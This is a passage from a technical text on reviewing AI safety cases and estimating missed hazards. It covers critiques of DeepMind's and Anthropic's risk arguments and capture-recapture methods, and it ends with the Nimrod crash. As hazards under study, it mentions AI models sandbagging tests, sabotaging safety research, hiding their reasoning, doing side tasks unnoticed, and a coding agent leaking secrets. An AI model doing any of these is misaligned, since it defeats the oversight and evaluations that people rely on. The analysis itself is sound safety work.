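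The reviewers also judged that the eleven awareness tests amounted to only about three different tests. Nine of them required the model to realise that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file. A model might fail all nine because it gives up easily or uses tools badly, not because it is unaware of its situation.

Sandbagging could spoil both the stealth tests and the awareness tests, and both sets leave out much of the surrounding system. These shared weaknesses undercut a reply DeepMind might make, that it needs only one of the two capabilities to be absent, so two weak pieces of evidence could add up to a strong one. If there were a 70% chance that Gemini lacked stealth and an independent 70% chance that it lacked awareness, there would be a 91% chance that it lacked at least one. Because the tests share weaknesses, the chance that both conclusions are wrong may be well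 above the remaining 9%.

The two reviewers who did the grading found that it forced them to examine the evidence carefully, but they said the grades were not directly useful. They recommend grading only if time permits.

### Building the opposite case

A defeater challenges one point. A *counter-case* organises several into an argument, with its own claims and evidence, that the original case does not justify its conclusion. It doesn't have to show that the system will cause harm. The reviewers wrote three:

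- the test results can't establish that Gemini lacks the two capabilities;
- DeepMind hasn't shown that human oversight will work as well on AI as on staff;
- tests of a model aren't enough without evidence about the organisation that runs it.

The third found a kind of gap that a reviewer checking DeepMind's claims one at a time might miss, because none of those claims concerned the organisation. For example, a model under test might have helped to write the software that scores the test. The company might also update the model after testing, or relax its oversight under commercial pressure. For the coding agent, a counter-case might be that approval gives little protection because the approver is busy, can't see the agent's commands, and reads a summary the agent wrote. Each point might seem manageable alone, but together they leave little reason to rely on the approver.

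A counter-case can also set too high a standard. The first counter-case includes the argument that safety-critical systems often need failure probabilities around one in a billion, which no amount of testing from the outside can demonstrate. This may be a sound reason not to rely on behavioural tests for the most dangerous uses, but it would apply equally to a much better set of tests, so it doesn't help identify which tests DeepMind left out.

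Some AI researchers have proposed a related document, the *risk case*, which would present the argument that a system is dangerous. Decision-makers would read it alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that safety engineers originally devised risk cases to replace safety cases, and that bodies such as the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That history doesn't count directly against counter-cases, because someone writing a counter-case only has to find a hole in the safety argument, not prove that the system is dangerous.

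How serious the review's criticisms are depends on what DeepMind meant its case to do. The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case for one. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, a document describing the model and its tests, cites the case, while a later version of the Frontier Safety Framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. Some of the complaints, such as the absence of a hazard log, would be unreasonable if the paper was only research. Others concern the rules of a notation, and one reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, co-developed the framework they used to judge compliance. The gap in the "needs both" premise matters either way, because the conclusion doesn't follow without that premise.

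Barrett, who led the review, later led the trial safety case for the fictional robotics company. That case reused parts of DeepMind's, but he and his colleagues withdrew the inherited warrant about oversight. They also suggest that AI developers publish safety cases for their models that customers can build on. A customer who built on such a case would also inherit its gaps, unless someone had looked for them first.

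### What METR saw at Anthropic

DeepMind's reviewers worked almost entirely from published documents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has had access to unpublished material when reviewing Anthropic's reports on the risks from its Claude models.

Anthropic's first sabotage risk report listed nine pathways by which a model's sabotage could contribute to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted that low risk on all nine would mean low sabotage risk overall, but found a gap in two of them, both about sabotage of safety research. Anthropic had concentrated on whether a model could spoil experiments or code, and METR pointed out that a model could also steer researchers towards less useful questions.

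METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers a report on Claude Opus 4.6 that lists only eight pathways, omitting an earlier one about leaks that sabotage the developer. METR again judged the list sufficient, without discussing the change. Anthropic may have had a good reason, such as covering leaks elsewhere, but a reviewer should ask for the reason whenever a hazard disappears between versions.

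The 2025 report had relied on the assumption that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale in a way that might give it more opportunity for sabotage. METR noticed that the new report omitted this assumption, although its argument about sabotage at other developers still depended on it. METR also objected that Anthropic had limited its overall assessment to internal use, which "assumed away" the possibility that misaligned behaviour could spread among outside copies of the model and then reach the company. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped the second objection but kept the first.

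By August 2026, the coverage claim had its own heading in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" among the claims in its argument about misalignment. Because the claim is written down, outsiders can now challenge it directly.

Access to private information changed some of METR's conclusions. During the 2025 review, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure might teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic made this correction because METR could question it, which readers of the published report could not do. Readers also can't see Anthropic's answers to the checklist,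 because METR was unable to publish them.

In March, METR withdrew several criticisms after private correspondence. It also learned of methodological problems in an experiment that tested whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and that the model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

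METR had less access in October 2026. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who see only a report can test its reasoning, but they have to take most of the underlying evidence on trust.

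The amount withheld has varied. METR thought the redactions in 2025 were small and justified, and found that the five in March had little influence on its conclusions. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about that evidence.

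As a condition of access, Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review in both March and October. It never did, and METR reported only one minor rewording in March and no redactions in October. METR has also continued to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even so, a right of veto makes favourable reviews less informative, because readers can't know whether an unfavourable one would have been published. The company with the coding agent could avoid this problem by agreeing beforehand that its reviewer may report any conclusion and must say where evidence has been withheld.

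### Using a language model as the reviewer

Four person-months is a long time for a company that updates its agent every few weeks, so replacing the outsiders with a language model is tempting. Anthropic's August report already includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk.

A company needs at least two figures to judge such a reviewer. *Recall* is the share of real defeaters that the model finds, and the false-alarm rate here is the share of its reported defeaters that are wrong. Suppose a model reads DeepMind's case and lists 50 doubts, including 14 of the 20 on the human reviewers' list. Its recall against that list is 70%. Experts examine the other 36 and accept six as real problems that the reviewers missed, leaving 30 false alarms, or 60% of the model's list. At an hour each, dismissing them would take one person less than a working week. That might be worthwhile,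 unless the experts get so used to dismissing doubts that they dismiss a real one.

The 70% is also easy to overrate because it measures agreement with six people, who must have missed some defeaters themselves. A newer model may also have been trained on their review, which is public. A cleaner test would use an unpublished case from which someone had deliberately removed an assumption. For example, the company could delete "no agent writes secrets to the shared folder" from its own argument and see whether the model reports the gap. It should also give the model the intact argument to see how often it reports a gap that isn't there.

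Language models may be most useful for comparisons that people find tedious. A model could compare every new version of a safety case with the previous one and list each hazard, pathway and assumption that is missing from the new version. This would flag the pathway and the assumption missing from Anthropic's 2026 report, though someone would still have to find out why they were left out. It would not reveal a hazard absent from both versions.

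A model that reviews the safety case for a system built on the same model may share the system's blind spots, and if the system has hidden aims, the reviewer may have them too. In its March review, METR recommended that Anthropic use several different language models for important checks, such as scanning training tasks for incentives to seek power, and have people verify the results. Anthropic's scan had failed to run on 4% of those tasks. The company did a basic human review of the missed tasks, which was possible only because it knew which ones they were.

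## Estimating how many hazards were missed

A company can find hazards missing from its own list by comparing it with a second list, written by a person or a language model. Some hazards may be missing from both lists, and the company can estimate how many from the overlap between the two.

The method is called *capture-recapture* and comes from biology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch. If it includes half of the marked fish, it probably includes about half of all the fish in the lake.

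### Two lists for the coding agent

Suppose a second team, which hasn't seen the company's twelve hazards, draws up its own list of ten, and six of the ten match. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it has also found half of all the hazards, its ten are half of the total, so the total is 20. In general, if the teams list n₁ and n₂ hazards and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

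N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The lists contain 16 different hazards (12 + 10 − 6), so about four are missing from both. This formula, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, can be biased when the numbers are small, and it gives no answer if the lists share nothing. Chapman's correction deals with both problems:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = (13 × 11) / 7 − 1 ≈ 19.4

Either way, the result depends heavily on how many hazards match:

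| Hazards on both lists | Different hazards found | Estimated total | With Chapman's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 24 | 22.8 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 19.4 |
| 7 | 15 | 17.1 | 16.9 |
| 9 | 13 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

Matching hazards is partly a matter of opinion. The company's H12 is "the agent has more access than its task needs". If the second team wrote "the agent can read the whole customer database", one person might call that the same hazard and another might not. Under the simpler formula, that decision could change the estimated number of missed hazards from four to seven.

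The last row of the table shows a worse problem. Suppose both teams had started from the same template and so found nine of the same hazards. The estimate would fall to 13.3, and since the teams would have found 13 between them, almost nothing would seem to be missing, even though the system was no safer. The formula gives the same result whether the teams agree because they found nearly everything or because they looked in the same places. The estimate can also be too high. If one team had concentrated on the network and the other on the database, they might have shared only two hazards, and the estimate would have been 60.

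Even teams that never communicate will tend to list too many of the same hazards, because some hazards are easier to find than others. Both teams will probably list the leaked password, for example. The overlap then consists largely of obvious hazards and is little help in estimating how many obscure ones were missed.

### The record in software inspections

Software engineers have had more practice with this method than safety analysts have. It was first used for software inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Several inspectors read the same document separately, and the overlap between the defects they find gives an estimate of how many they all missed.

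*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated inspections of a document with 30 defects, running 1,000 simulations for each of 48 combinations of inspector skill and defect difficulty. With two good inspectors and 30 easy defects, the median error of Chapman's estimate was zero. With equally good inspectors but 20 hard defects and 10 easy ones, the median estimate was 53% too low, at about 14 defects instead of 30.

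Chapman's estimate was still the best of the six they tried for deciding whether to inspect a document again. Most of the others often failed to produce a number when the inspectors' findings overlapped little. An estimate that is somewhat too low can still lead to the right decision if it falls on the correct side of the threshold.

Real inspections gave similar results. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used data from professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center who had read requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. The researchers combined individual results to represent teams of different sizes. The estimates were generally too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no estimator met their standard, which included a typical error of at most 20%.

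They recommended the *jackknife* estimator, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it multiplies the number of items that only one of k people found by (k − 1)/k and adds the result to the total number found. Suppose four analysts together list 16 hazards, six of which only one analyst noticed. The estimated total is 16 + 6 × 3/4 = 20.5. Four people working separately would therefore give the company a better basis for an estimate than two teams that each hand in a single list. But the jackknife can still be far off when there are too few people. With three inspectors, its median error was −27%.

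It takes less work to ask the inspectors how many of the hazards they think they found. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which such guesses had a median error of zero, but warn that a decision based only on guesses is hard for others to check. The students in the STRIDE experiment seemed unaware of how many threats they had missed, so guesses may not be this accurate everywhere.

### Two contractors' hazard logs

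In *Measuring Hazard Identification*, Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006) applied capture-recapture to hazards on a British Ministry of Defence project. Two contractors competing to supply equipment for a land vehicle worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and spent almost the same time on tasks related to finding hazards (344 and 350 hours). An independent auditor matched their hazard logs halfway through, and a different auditor, who hadn't seen the first result, matched them at the end.

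| | Halfway, with optional extras | Halfway, without them | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 46 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 | 40 | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 22 | 35 |
| Found by either | 64 | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 83.6 | 67.5 | 46.9 |

The customer later dropped the extras, so the second and third columns are the fairer comparison. The estimated number of hazards missing from both logs fell from about 11 to about one. Caseley and colleagues suggest that the analyses had matured, which is plausible. But both contractors used HAZOP together with checklists and experience from similar projects, so they may also have missed the same hazards. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that HAZOP rests on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. If she is right, two HAZOP teams could agree closely and both miss the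 hazards those assumptions exclude.

Some of the change could also have come from the auditors. One contractor listed "human error" as a single entry, while the other listed stressful working conditions, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications separately. The auditors had to decide how many matches that made, and different auditors might decide differently.

The comparison was useful whether or not the estimate was accurate. Only one contractor had listed excessive vibration, and only the other had listed inadequate ventilation. At the end, the ministry told the winning contractor about some hazards it might have missed.

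Software can do the matching, but the result depends heavily on the matching rule. When Tetteh and colleagues compared analyses by different language models, a rule based on shared words found fewer matches than one based on similarity of meaning, by 43 to 61 percentage points. Suppose two models each list 100 unsafe actions. The estimated total is 333 if the rule matches 30 of them, but only 125 if it matches 80. The company should choose the rule before it sees the result, and have a person check a sample of the matches.

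### Planting hazards on purpose

*Seeding* needs only one team. Someone plants hazards in the description of the system and counts how many the analysts find. For the coding agent, a planted hazard could be a nightly job that copies the agent's notes to another company's server. Suppose the analysts find eight of ten planted hazards, along with twelve real ones. If they are equally good at finding planted and real hazards, the twelve are 80% of the real ones, so the total is 15 and they missed three.

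Briand and colleagues trace the idea to Mills, who proposed it in 1972 for estimating the number of defects in software. They also report the main objection, from Musa and others, that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. If the planted hazards were twice as likely to be found as the real ones, the analysts would have found only 40% of the real ones and missed 18 instead of three.

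One remedy is to plant real mistakes. The experimenters reinserted defects that people had actually made into the NASA documents. The company could reconstruct leaks and deletions that other companies' agents have caused, provided that the analysts don't recognise them.

Seeding also works for splits, such as when someone deletes an assumption to test a language-model reviewer. To test human analysts, somebody could take twenty complete splits, remove a subgoal or an assumption from ten of them, and ask the analysts which ones are incomplete. The results also show which kinds of gap a team tends to miss, which matters because a team that overlooks missing assumptions needs different help from one that overlooks missing subgoals.

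Tetteh and colleagues ran something close to a seeding test. They wrote 21 principles for how an AI safety-analysis tool should behave and eight for governing the system around it, then counted how many reappeared when pairs of language models analysed the tool. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 18 of the 21 and all of the eight. A weaker pair recovered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. The test was not blind, because the models' instructions included the principles. The weaker pair's score shows that a model can overlook a hazard even when its instructions point to it.

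### Comparing analyses with what went wrong

Accidents provide another standard of comparison, one that no analyst wrote. In the 1980s Jouko Suokas used them to test methods of hazard analysis in Finland. His 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, distinguished three measures. *Reliability* concerns whether independent analysts find the same things in the same system. *Coverage* is the share of hazards within a method's scope that the method finds, with other methods as the reference. *Validity* is the share of the factors in actual accidents that the analysis had identified.

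Caseley and colleagues report his results for HAZOP as 89% coverage, measured against other methods, and 71% validity, measured against accidents. The gap suggests that other methods are a more lenient standard than accidents. Reliability for hazards reached 100% in only one of three studies, and it fell as low as 50% when he included the events and conditions that lead to hazards. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

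Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a databank. They judged which contributing factors four methods, including HAZOP and FMEA, would have identified:

| Part of the system | Share of contributing factors identified |
|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 66% |
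| People | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |
| All | 55% |

Nobody applied the methods to these plants for the study. The evaluators judged what an analysis would have found while already knowing what had gone wrong, which could easily have made them generous to the methods. The differences between the rows are still a warning for the company, because several of its hazards, such as H4 (the vulnerability that the records show as fixed), depend on people and records.

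A Danish project came closer to a real test, because the analysts studied a plant while others were designing and building it. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes the work, which covered equipment for separating methanol from another chemical. A HAZOP led to 12 changes in the design. A second analysis, which asked what would happen if the operator got each step of the operating procedure wrong, led to 23 more. A third analysis took about 20 minutes and found a hazard that the first two had missed.

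The engineers then started the plant and recorded 20 technical problems. Many were ordinary faults, such as leaking flanges, but the engineers also discovered that a single controller failure could open the valve at the bottom of the distillation vessel at any time and might release boiling methanol. Taylor and colleagues call this "a serious oversight". The analysts had noticed a general version of the problem earlier, so capture-recapture would have counted this hazard as found. But they had described the necessary action ambiguously and solved only part of the problem.

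They wrote their report just after the plant started, and said that only several years of operation would show how successful the analysis had been. Any comparison with accident records has a similar limit, because the records don't include hazards that haven't yet caused an accident.

### The chance that the next failure is new

The company also has test results, which allow a different estimate. Suppose 400 test runs of the coding agent have failed, and the testers have sorted the failures into types, such as "password in a commit" or "deleted the wrong directory". Five types have occurred only once. The *Good-Turing* estimate of the chance that the next failing run shows a new type is

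5 / 400 = 1.25%

We can see why by setting aside one of the 400 runs at random. Its type is missing from the other 399 only if it is one of the five runs whose type occurred once, and the chance of that is 5 in 400. The next run should have about the same chance of being a type not yet seen.

The estimate is a probability and doesn't measure how many types were missed. The 1.25% might belong to one undiscovered type or be spread over a thousand very rare ones. It also applies only to failing runs. If 2% of tasks fail and staff give the agent 10,000 tasks a week, about 200 will fail, two or three of them in a way that testing never revealed.

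These figures depend on two assumptions. The first is that the testers label failures consistently. If they put every failure under "leaked secret" or "damaged data", no type will occur only once, and the estimate will be zero. If they give every failure its own name, the estimate will be 100%.

Second, future runs have to come from the same mix of tasks as the tests. Testers can break this assumption by running 20 tasks many times each. A failure peculiar to one task will then probably appear several times, so few types of failure will occur only once, even though a new task might well produce a new type. Deployment breaks the assumption more thoroughly, because staff give the agent jobs that the testers didn't think of, the company connects new tools, and the supplier changes the model. An outsider trying to cause a failure also doesn't choose tasks at random.

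Researchers have also applied this estimate to *fuzzing*, in which software feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats each new behaviour, such as a new path through the program's code, as a newly discovered species. The chance that the next input reveals a new behaviour measures the remaining risk. Böhme compared the Good-Turing estimate with simpler ones based on how long the latest discoveries took, and found the simpler ones unreliable.

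*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that a security assessor could use such a figure to estimate the chance that an attacker finds a vulnerability the assessor missed, provided the attacker has no more resources and no better fuzzer than the assessor. The estimate does not cover more capable attackers. The paper also calls for studies of how well the estimators perform on different programs, and for methods that work when the current assumptions fail.

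### Counting failures of language models

Similar counts are possible for AI red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports six measures, including how fast its automated system finds vulnerabilities, how severe they are, and how many of six threat categories they cover. All six measures describe what the system found or how trustworthy the findings are. A Good-Turing estimate would also require the number of vulnerability types that appeared only once. The estimate would be hard to interpret because the system keeps refining its prompts, so the next prompt doesn't come from the same mix as the earlier ones.

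*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that, within one field of use, the number of recurring failure types grows at most with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. If the growth were logarithmic, going from 100 failures to 1,000 would reveal as many new types as going from 1,000 to 10,000, so discoveries would become rarer but never stop. The paper presents this as an assumption and says it still needs to be tested by counting the types found in samples of different sizes.

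The company could run that test on its own results by counting the types in random samples of 50, 100 and 200 failing runs, and then in all 400. If the count is still climbing steeply at 400, more types are likely to appear. The test is closely related to the Good-Turing estimate, because the average rise in the count from 399 runs to 400 is exactly 5/400.

### What the counts leave out

None of these methods estimates how bad the missing hazards are. Taylor and colleagues distinguish two meanings of completeness: the share of risk sources that an analysis finds, and the share of expected loss that those sources account for. If the company has found 16 of 20 hazards, its analysis is 80% complete by the first measure. But if one of the four missing hazards accounts for more expected loss than the other 19 combined, the analysis is less than 50% complete by the second.

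The severity of missed hazards can't be inferred from the hazards already found, partly because analysts disagree even about those. The two defence contractors gave the same severity to only 23 of the 35 hazards they shared. For two of the others, one contractor's rating was "negligible" and the other's "catastrophic". Some of the disagreements came from differences between their designs, such as one contractor's use of more toxic materials. An estimate that four hazards are missing includes no design or description from which to judge their severity.

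The counts also leave out hazards that none of the analysts could have found. Capture-recapture assumes that each hazard had some chance of appearing on either list, and Good-Turing covers only failures that the tests can produce and the testers can recognise. At the Danish plant, the HAZOP missed several problems because nobody had yet written the operating procedures. Ten teams with the same drawings would probably have missed them too, and their lists might have agreed closely enough to give an estimate that almost nothing was missing.

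## Deciding when to stop and when to reopen the analysis

A hazard might be missing from every list, so analysts could search forever. The company wants to deploy its agent, so somebody has to decide when the analysis is good enough and what would justify reopening it.

Under van Lamsweerde and Letier's rule for obstacles, analysts may stop once they consider the remaining obstacles acceptable without a remedy. The analysts set this threshold by weighing risk against cost, a calculation that van Lamsweerde and Letier leave to others.

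This rule works better for deciding when to stop fixing obstacles than for deciding when to stop looking for them. The "remaining" obstacles can only be those that somebody has found, so a team that had searched for ten minutes could satisfy the rule. Even a search that is meant to be exhaustive has no natural end, because analysts can always write down one more leftover case. The company therefore has to choose an end point, and it should do so before the work starts, because any list looks finished when a deadline is close. It could ask for more where the harm would be worse:

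| Worst likely harm | The search may stop when | Who may accept an obstacle without a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' data leaks or is lost for good | A second team and an outside reviewer have each looked, and the latest round produced no new serious hazard | A director |
| The product is offline for some hours | A second person has gone through every leftover case | The head of engineering |
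| Staff lose an afternoon's work | The analysts have gone through the standard prompts once | The team's manager |

Van Lamsweerde and Letier also warn against choosing a remedy too early, because an obstacle that looks minor may later block an important goal that nobody had yet written down. The company runs the same risk when it decides that an obstacle needs no remedy, so it should treat each such decision as provisional.

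### A signed list of doubts and accepted risks

When the analysis stops, some doubts and risks will remain unresolved. The company can keep them in a single list that records why each one was accepted, who accepted it, when the acceptance expires, and which events would end it sooner. One entry might read: "The filter does not recognise encoded passwords. We accept this until 1 March because the agent's machine holds only a read-only password. We will reopen the analysis sooner if the agent gets write access."

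In British military aviation, the Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, similarly makes a named senior person responsible for confirming that the remaining risk is tolerable, given what the operation is worth. Its worked example includes the claim that written orders deal with the hazards, and records the easily omitted assumption that somebody has identified all the credible hazards. The manual requires a justification for this assumption elsewhere in the safety case.

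### Adding up the obstacles that remain

Obstacles that are acceptable one at a time may be unacceptable together. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, in *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models*, give each important goal a required degree of satisfaction, the smallest share of cases in which it must hold. They then estimate the actual share from the obstacles and compare the two. The calculation runs up the tree:

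1. Experts estimate the chance of each of the most specific obstacles.
2. Where several obstacles have to occur together to cause a failure, the analysts multiply their chances. Where any one is enough, the chance of failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Both formulas assume that the obstacles are independent.
3. The analysts carry the result up to the goal that the obstacles block, and from there to its parent goals.

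Cailliau (2018), in *Software Requirements Engineering*, describes a pump that must supply water when a cooling system fails. The pump loses power if the main supply (5%) and the diesel generator (1%) both fail, a 0.05% chance. It also stops if there is a fault in the cabling (2%), the backup battery (2%), the pump's mechanical parts (14%) or its electrical parts (1%). Together these give an 18.3% chance of failure, so the goal of supplying water is met in 81.7% of cases.

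Multiplying probabilities gives the wrong answer when failures share a cause. Suppose a power failure with a 4% chance would stop both the pump and a valve. Multiplying 96% by 96% gives about 92% for the goal that needs both, but this counts the same power failure twice, and the correct figure is 96%. Cailliau avoids the error by first working out which combinations of the most specific obstacles defeat the top goal. Double counting made this estimate too cautious, but a shared cause that nobody has listed can make a result far too optimistic. If one flood could stop both the main supply and the generator, the 0.05% would be much too low.

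For the coding agent, suppose the experts estimate three independent obstacles to keeping secrets out of network requests:

| Obstacle | Chance per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| The agent sends a secret that the filter does not recognise | 1 |
| The agent sends a secret while the filter is in log-only mode | 0.2 |
| The agent sends a secret through a tool that bypasses the filter | 0.05 |

Any one of these is enough for a leak, so the chance of a leak in a single task is about 1.25 in 10,000. Over 10,000 tasks, the chance of at least one leak is

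1 − (1 − 0.000125)^10,000 ≈ 71%

Removing the first obstacle completely would still leave a 22% chance. If the company will accept only a 1% chance, even the rarest of the three is too likely, since it alone gives almost 5%. A manager who saw only "0.05 in 10,000" might well have accepted that risk.

Such small figures are also hard to check. To show with 95% confidence that an obstacle occurs in at most 0.05 of every 10,000 tasks, testers would need to run about 600,000 tasks without seeing it. In practice the figure will come from someone's judgement, and Cailliau has experts give both their best estimate and how uncertain they are.

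Cailliau calls an obstacle *critical* if it pushes a goal below its required level. In the full pump example, three obstacles were critical by themselves, and 39 of the 91 pairs of obstacles were critical. Thirty-six of these pairs included one of the original three, but the other three pairs contained only obstacles that had looked acceptable alone. Cailliau would have analysts resolve the critical obstacles, move on to larger combinations, and stop when no combination is both likely and critical.

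The same arithmetic helps decide how long to keep analysing countermeasures, a question van Lamsweerde left open in his work on attackers. Cailliau calculates the figure for the top goal twice, once as if the countermeasure always failed and once as if it always worked. For a second pump, the results are 81.74% and 94.94%. Because they differ by 13.2 percentage points, he thinks it may be worth looking for obstacles to the second pump. Having software instead of an operator request the water raised the figure only to 81.77%, so a long search for obstacles to that change would be hard to justify.

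A hazard that nobody listed counts as zero in the calculation, however careful the analysts are. Suppose the backup service also leaks a secret in 2 of every 10,000 tasks, and nobody listed this hazard. The true chance of a leak over 10,000 tasks is then about 96%, but the calculation still gives 71%. If the company removed all three listed obstacles, the calculation would give zero, but the true chance would be about 86%. Estimating that four hazards are missing doesn't correct the calculation, because the estimate gives no probability for any of them.

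### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel most likely overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct.

The Nimrod's safety case was drawn up in three phases between 2001 and 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two and the defence ministry's Nimrod project team the third, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review, published in October 2009. In its executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The hazard that mattered, H73, was in both groups. It was the risk of a catastrophic fire from the duct.

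At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left in this state. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off happened during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The project team then went through the outstanding risks itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". None of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's home base had helped with the safety case, and very few knew that it existed.

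Haddon-Cave blamed all three organisations and named individuals in each. He also blamed a general belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which reduced the safety case to paperwork. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, he blamed years of budget cuts and reorganisation as well, including a target of reducing one department's costs by 20% in about five years. A team that reviewed the Nimrod fleet in 1998 had warned about the conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. Its concerns were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment" in the notes of a meeting that year.

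Haddon-Cave has said in speeches that the safety case missed obvious risks. The analysts did list H73, but three organisations then let it through without a proper assessment, so a search for missing hazards would not have helped. H73 is easier to pick out now than it was in 2004, when it was one of many open entries, but people could see at the time that 40% of the entries were open.

Formally, the project team even followed van Lamsweerde and Letier's rule, since it had declared the remaining risk acceptable. But signing off means little unless the person signing knows what risk remains. The company with the coding agent could require that nobody sign while any hazard is unclassified, and print the number of open hazards directly above the signature. It could also have the person who approves pull requests read the list, since that person knows how carefully people review changes when they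 are busy.

### What should reopen the analysis

The company should decide in advance which events will send the analysts back to work, and how far back:

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| The agent gets a new tool or permission | The control structure, the list of ways data can leave, and every split that relies on that list |
| The supplier releases a new model version | All test results, and every claim that the agent lacks some skill |
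| New people can use the agent or write text that it reads | The attackers that the anti-goal trees assume |
| An assumption turns out to be false | Every split and every accepted risk that depends on it |
| An incident fits no listed hazard | The list of hazards, and the step of the analysis that should have found this one |

Trace links marked as suspect will identify much of this work, if someone recorded them. The analysts also need a precise statement of what the old analysis covered. *MASSC Issue 3* requires each military safety case to define the aircraft, the kind of operation and the environment. When a squadron gets a new task outside that definition, its staff can see that the existing argument doesn't cover it. They re-examine the argument and, if it no longer holds, add new analysis for whatever the task has changed.

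Analysing only the change saves effort, but it can miss an interaction with an older part of the system. The Nimrod's manufacturers fitted the original hot-air duct in about 1969, extended the system in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. Engineers who examined only the refuelling equipment in 1989 could have found that it worked without asking where the fuel would go if it overflowed. When the company gives its agent a new tool, the analysts should check it in combination with each existing tool, including those that have never caused trouble.

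Some changes are too gradual to count as an event. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) lists seven steps that led to an aircraft accident, including heavier use of the aircraft, growing maintenance problems as it aged, and a history of fuel leaks that people had come to regard as normal. The person who approves an agent's pull requests might get ten a day in January and sixty a day in June, even if nobody changes the system. Such gradual changes are a reason to put an expiry date on every accepted risk.

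Measurements can also reveal a gradual change. Cailliau proposes monitoring obstacles while a system runs and recalculating the goals from what happens. In a test with 10,000 goals and 10,000 obstacles, his software took about 18 seconds to prepare and evaluate the model, but 5 milliseconds to recalculate the result. If the experts' estimate of 0.2 secrets sent per 10,000 tasks were right, the chance of the agent sending two or more in that many tasks would be less than 2%. So if the company finds that the agent sent a secret twice in 10,000 tasks during log-only mode, the estimate is probably too low, and the company should reconsider any risk it accepted because of it.

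Such monitoring covers only the listed obstacles. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The people responsible for the safety case needed to connect the rupture with H73 and reopen the assessment.

### Hazards that appear only in operation

Engineers keep discovering requirements after a system enters service, even on carefully prepared projects. *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2003) examines changes to the requirements for the onboard software of seven spacecraft that resulted from anomalies after launch. Lutz and Mikulski were surprised to find that the earlier requirements had rarely been wrong. Engineers mostly added new requirements to handle rare events or to compensate for hardware failures or limitations.

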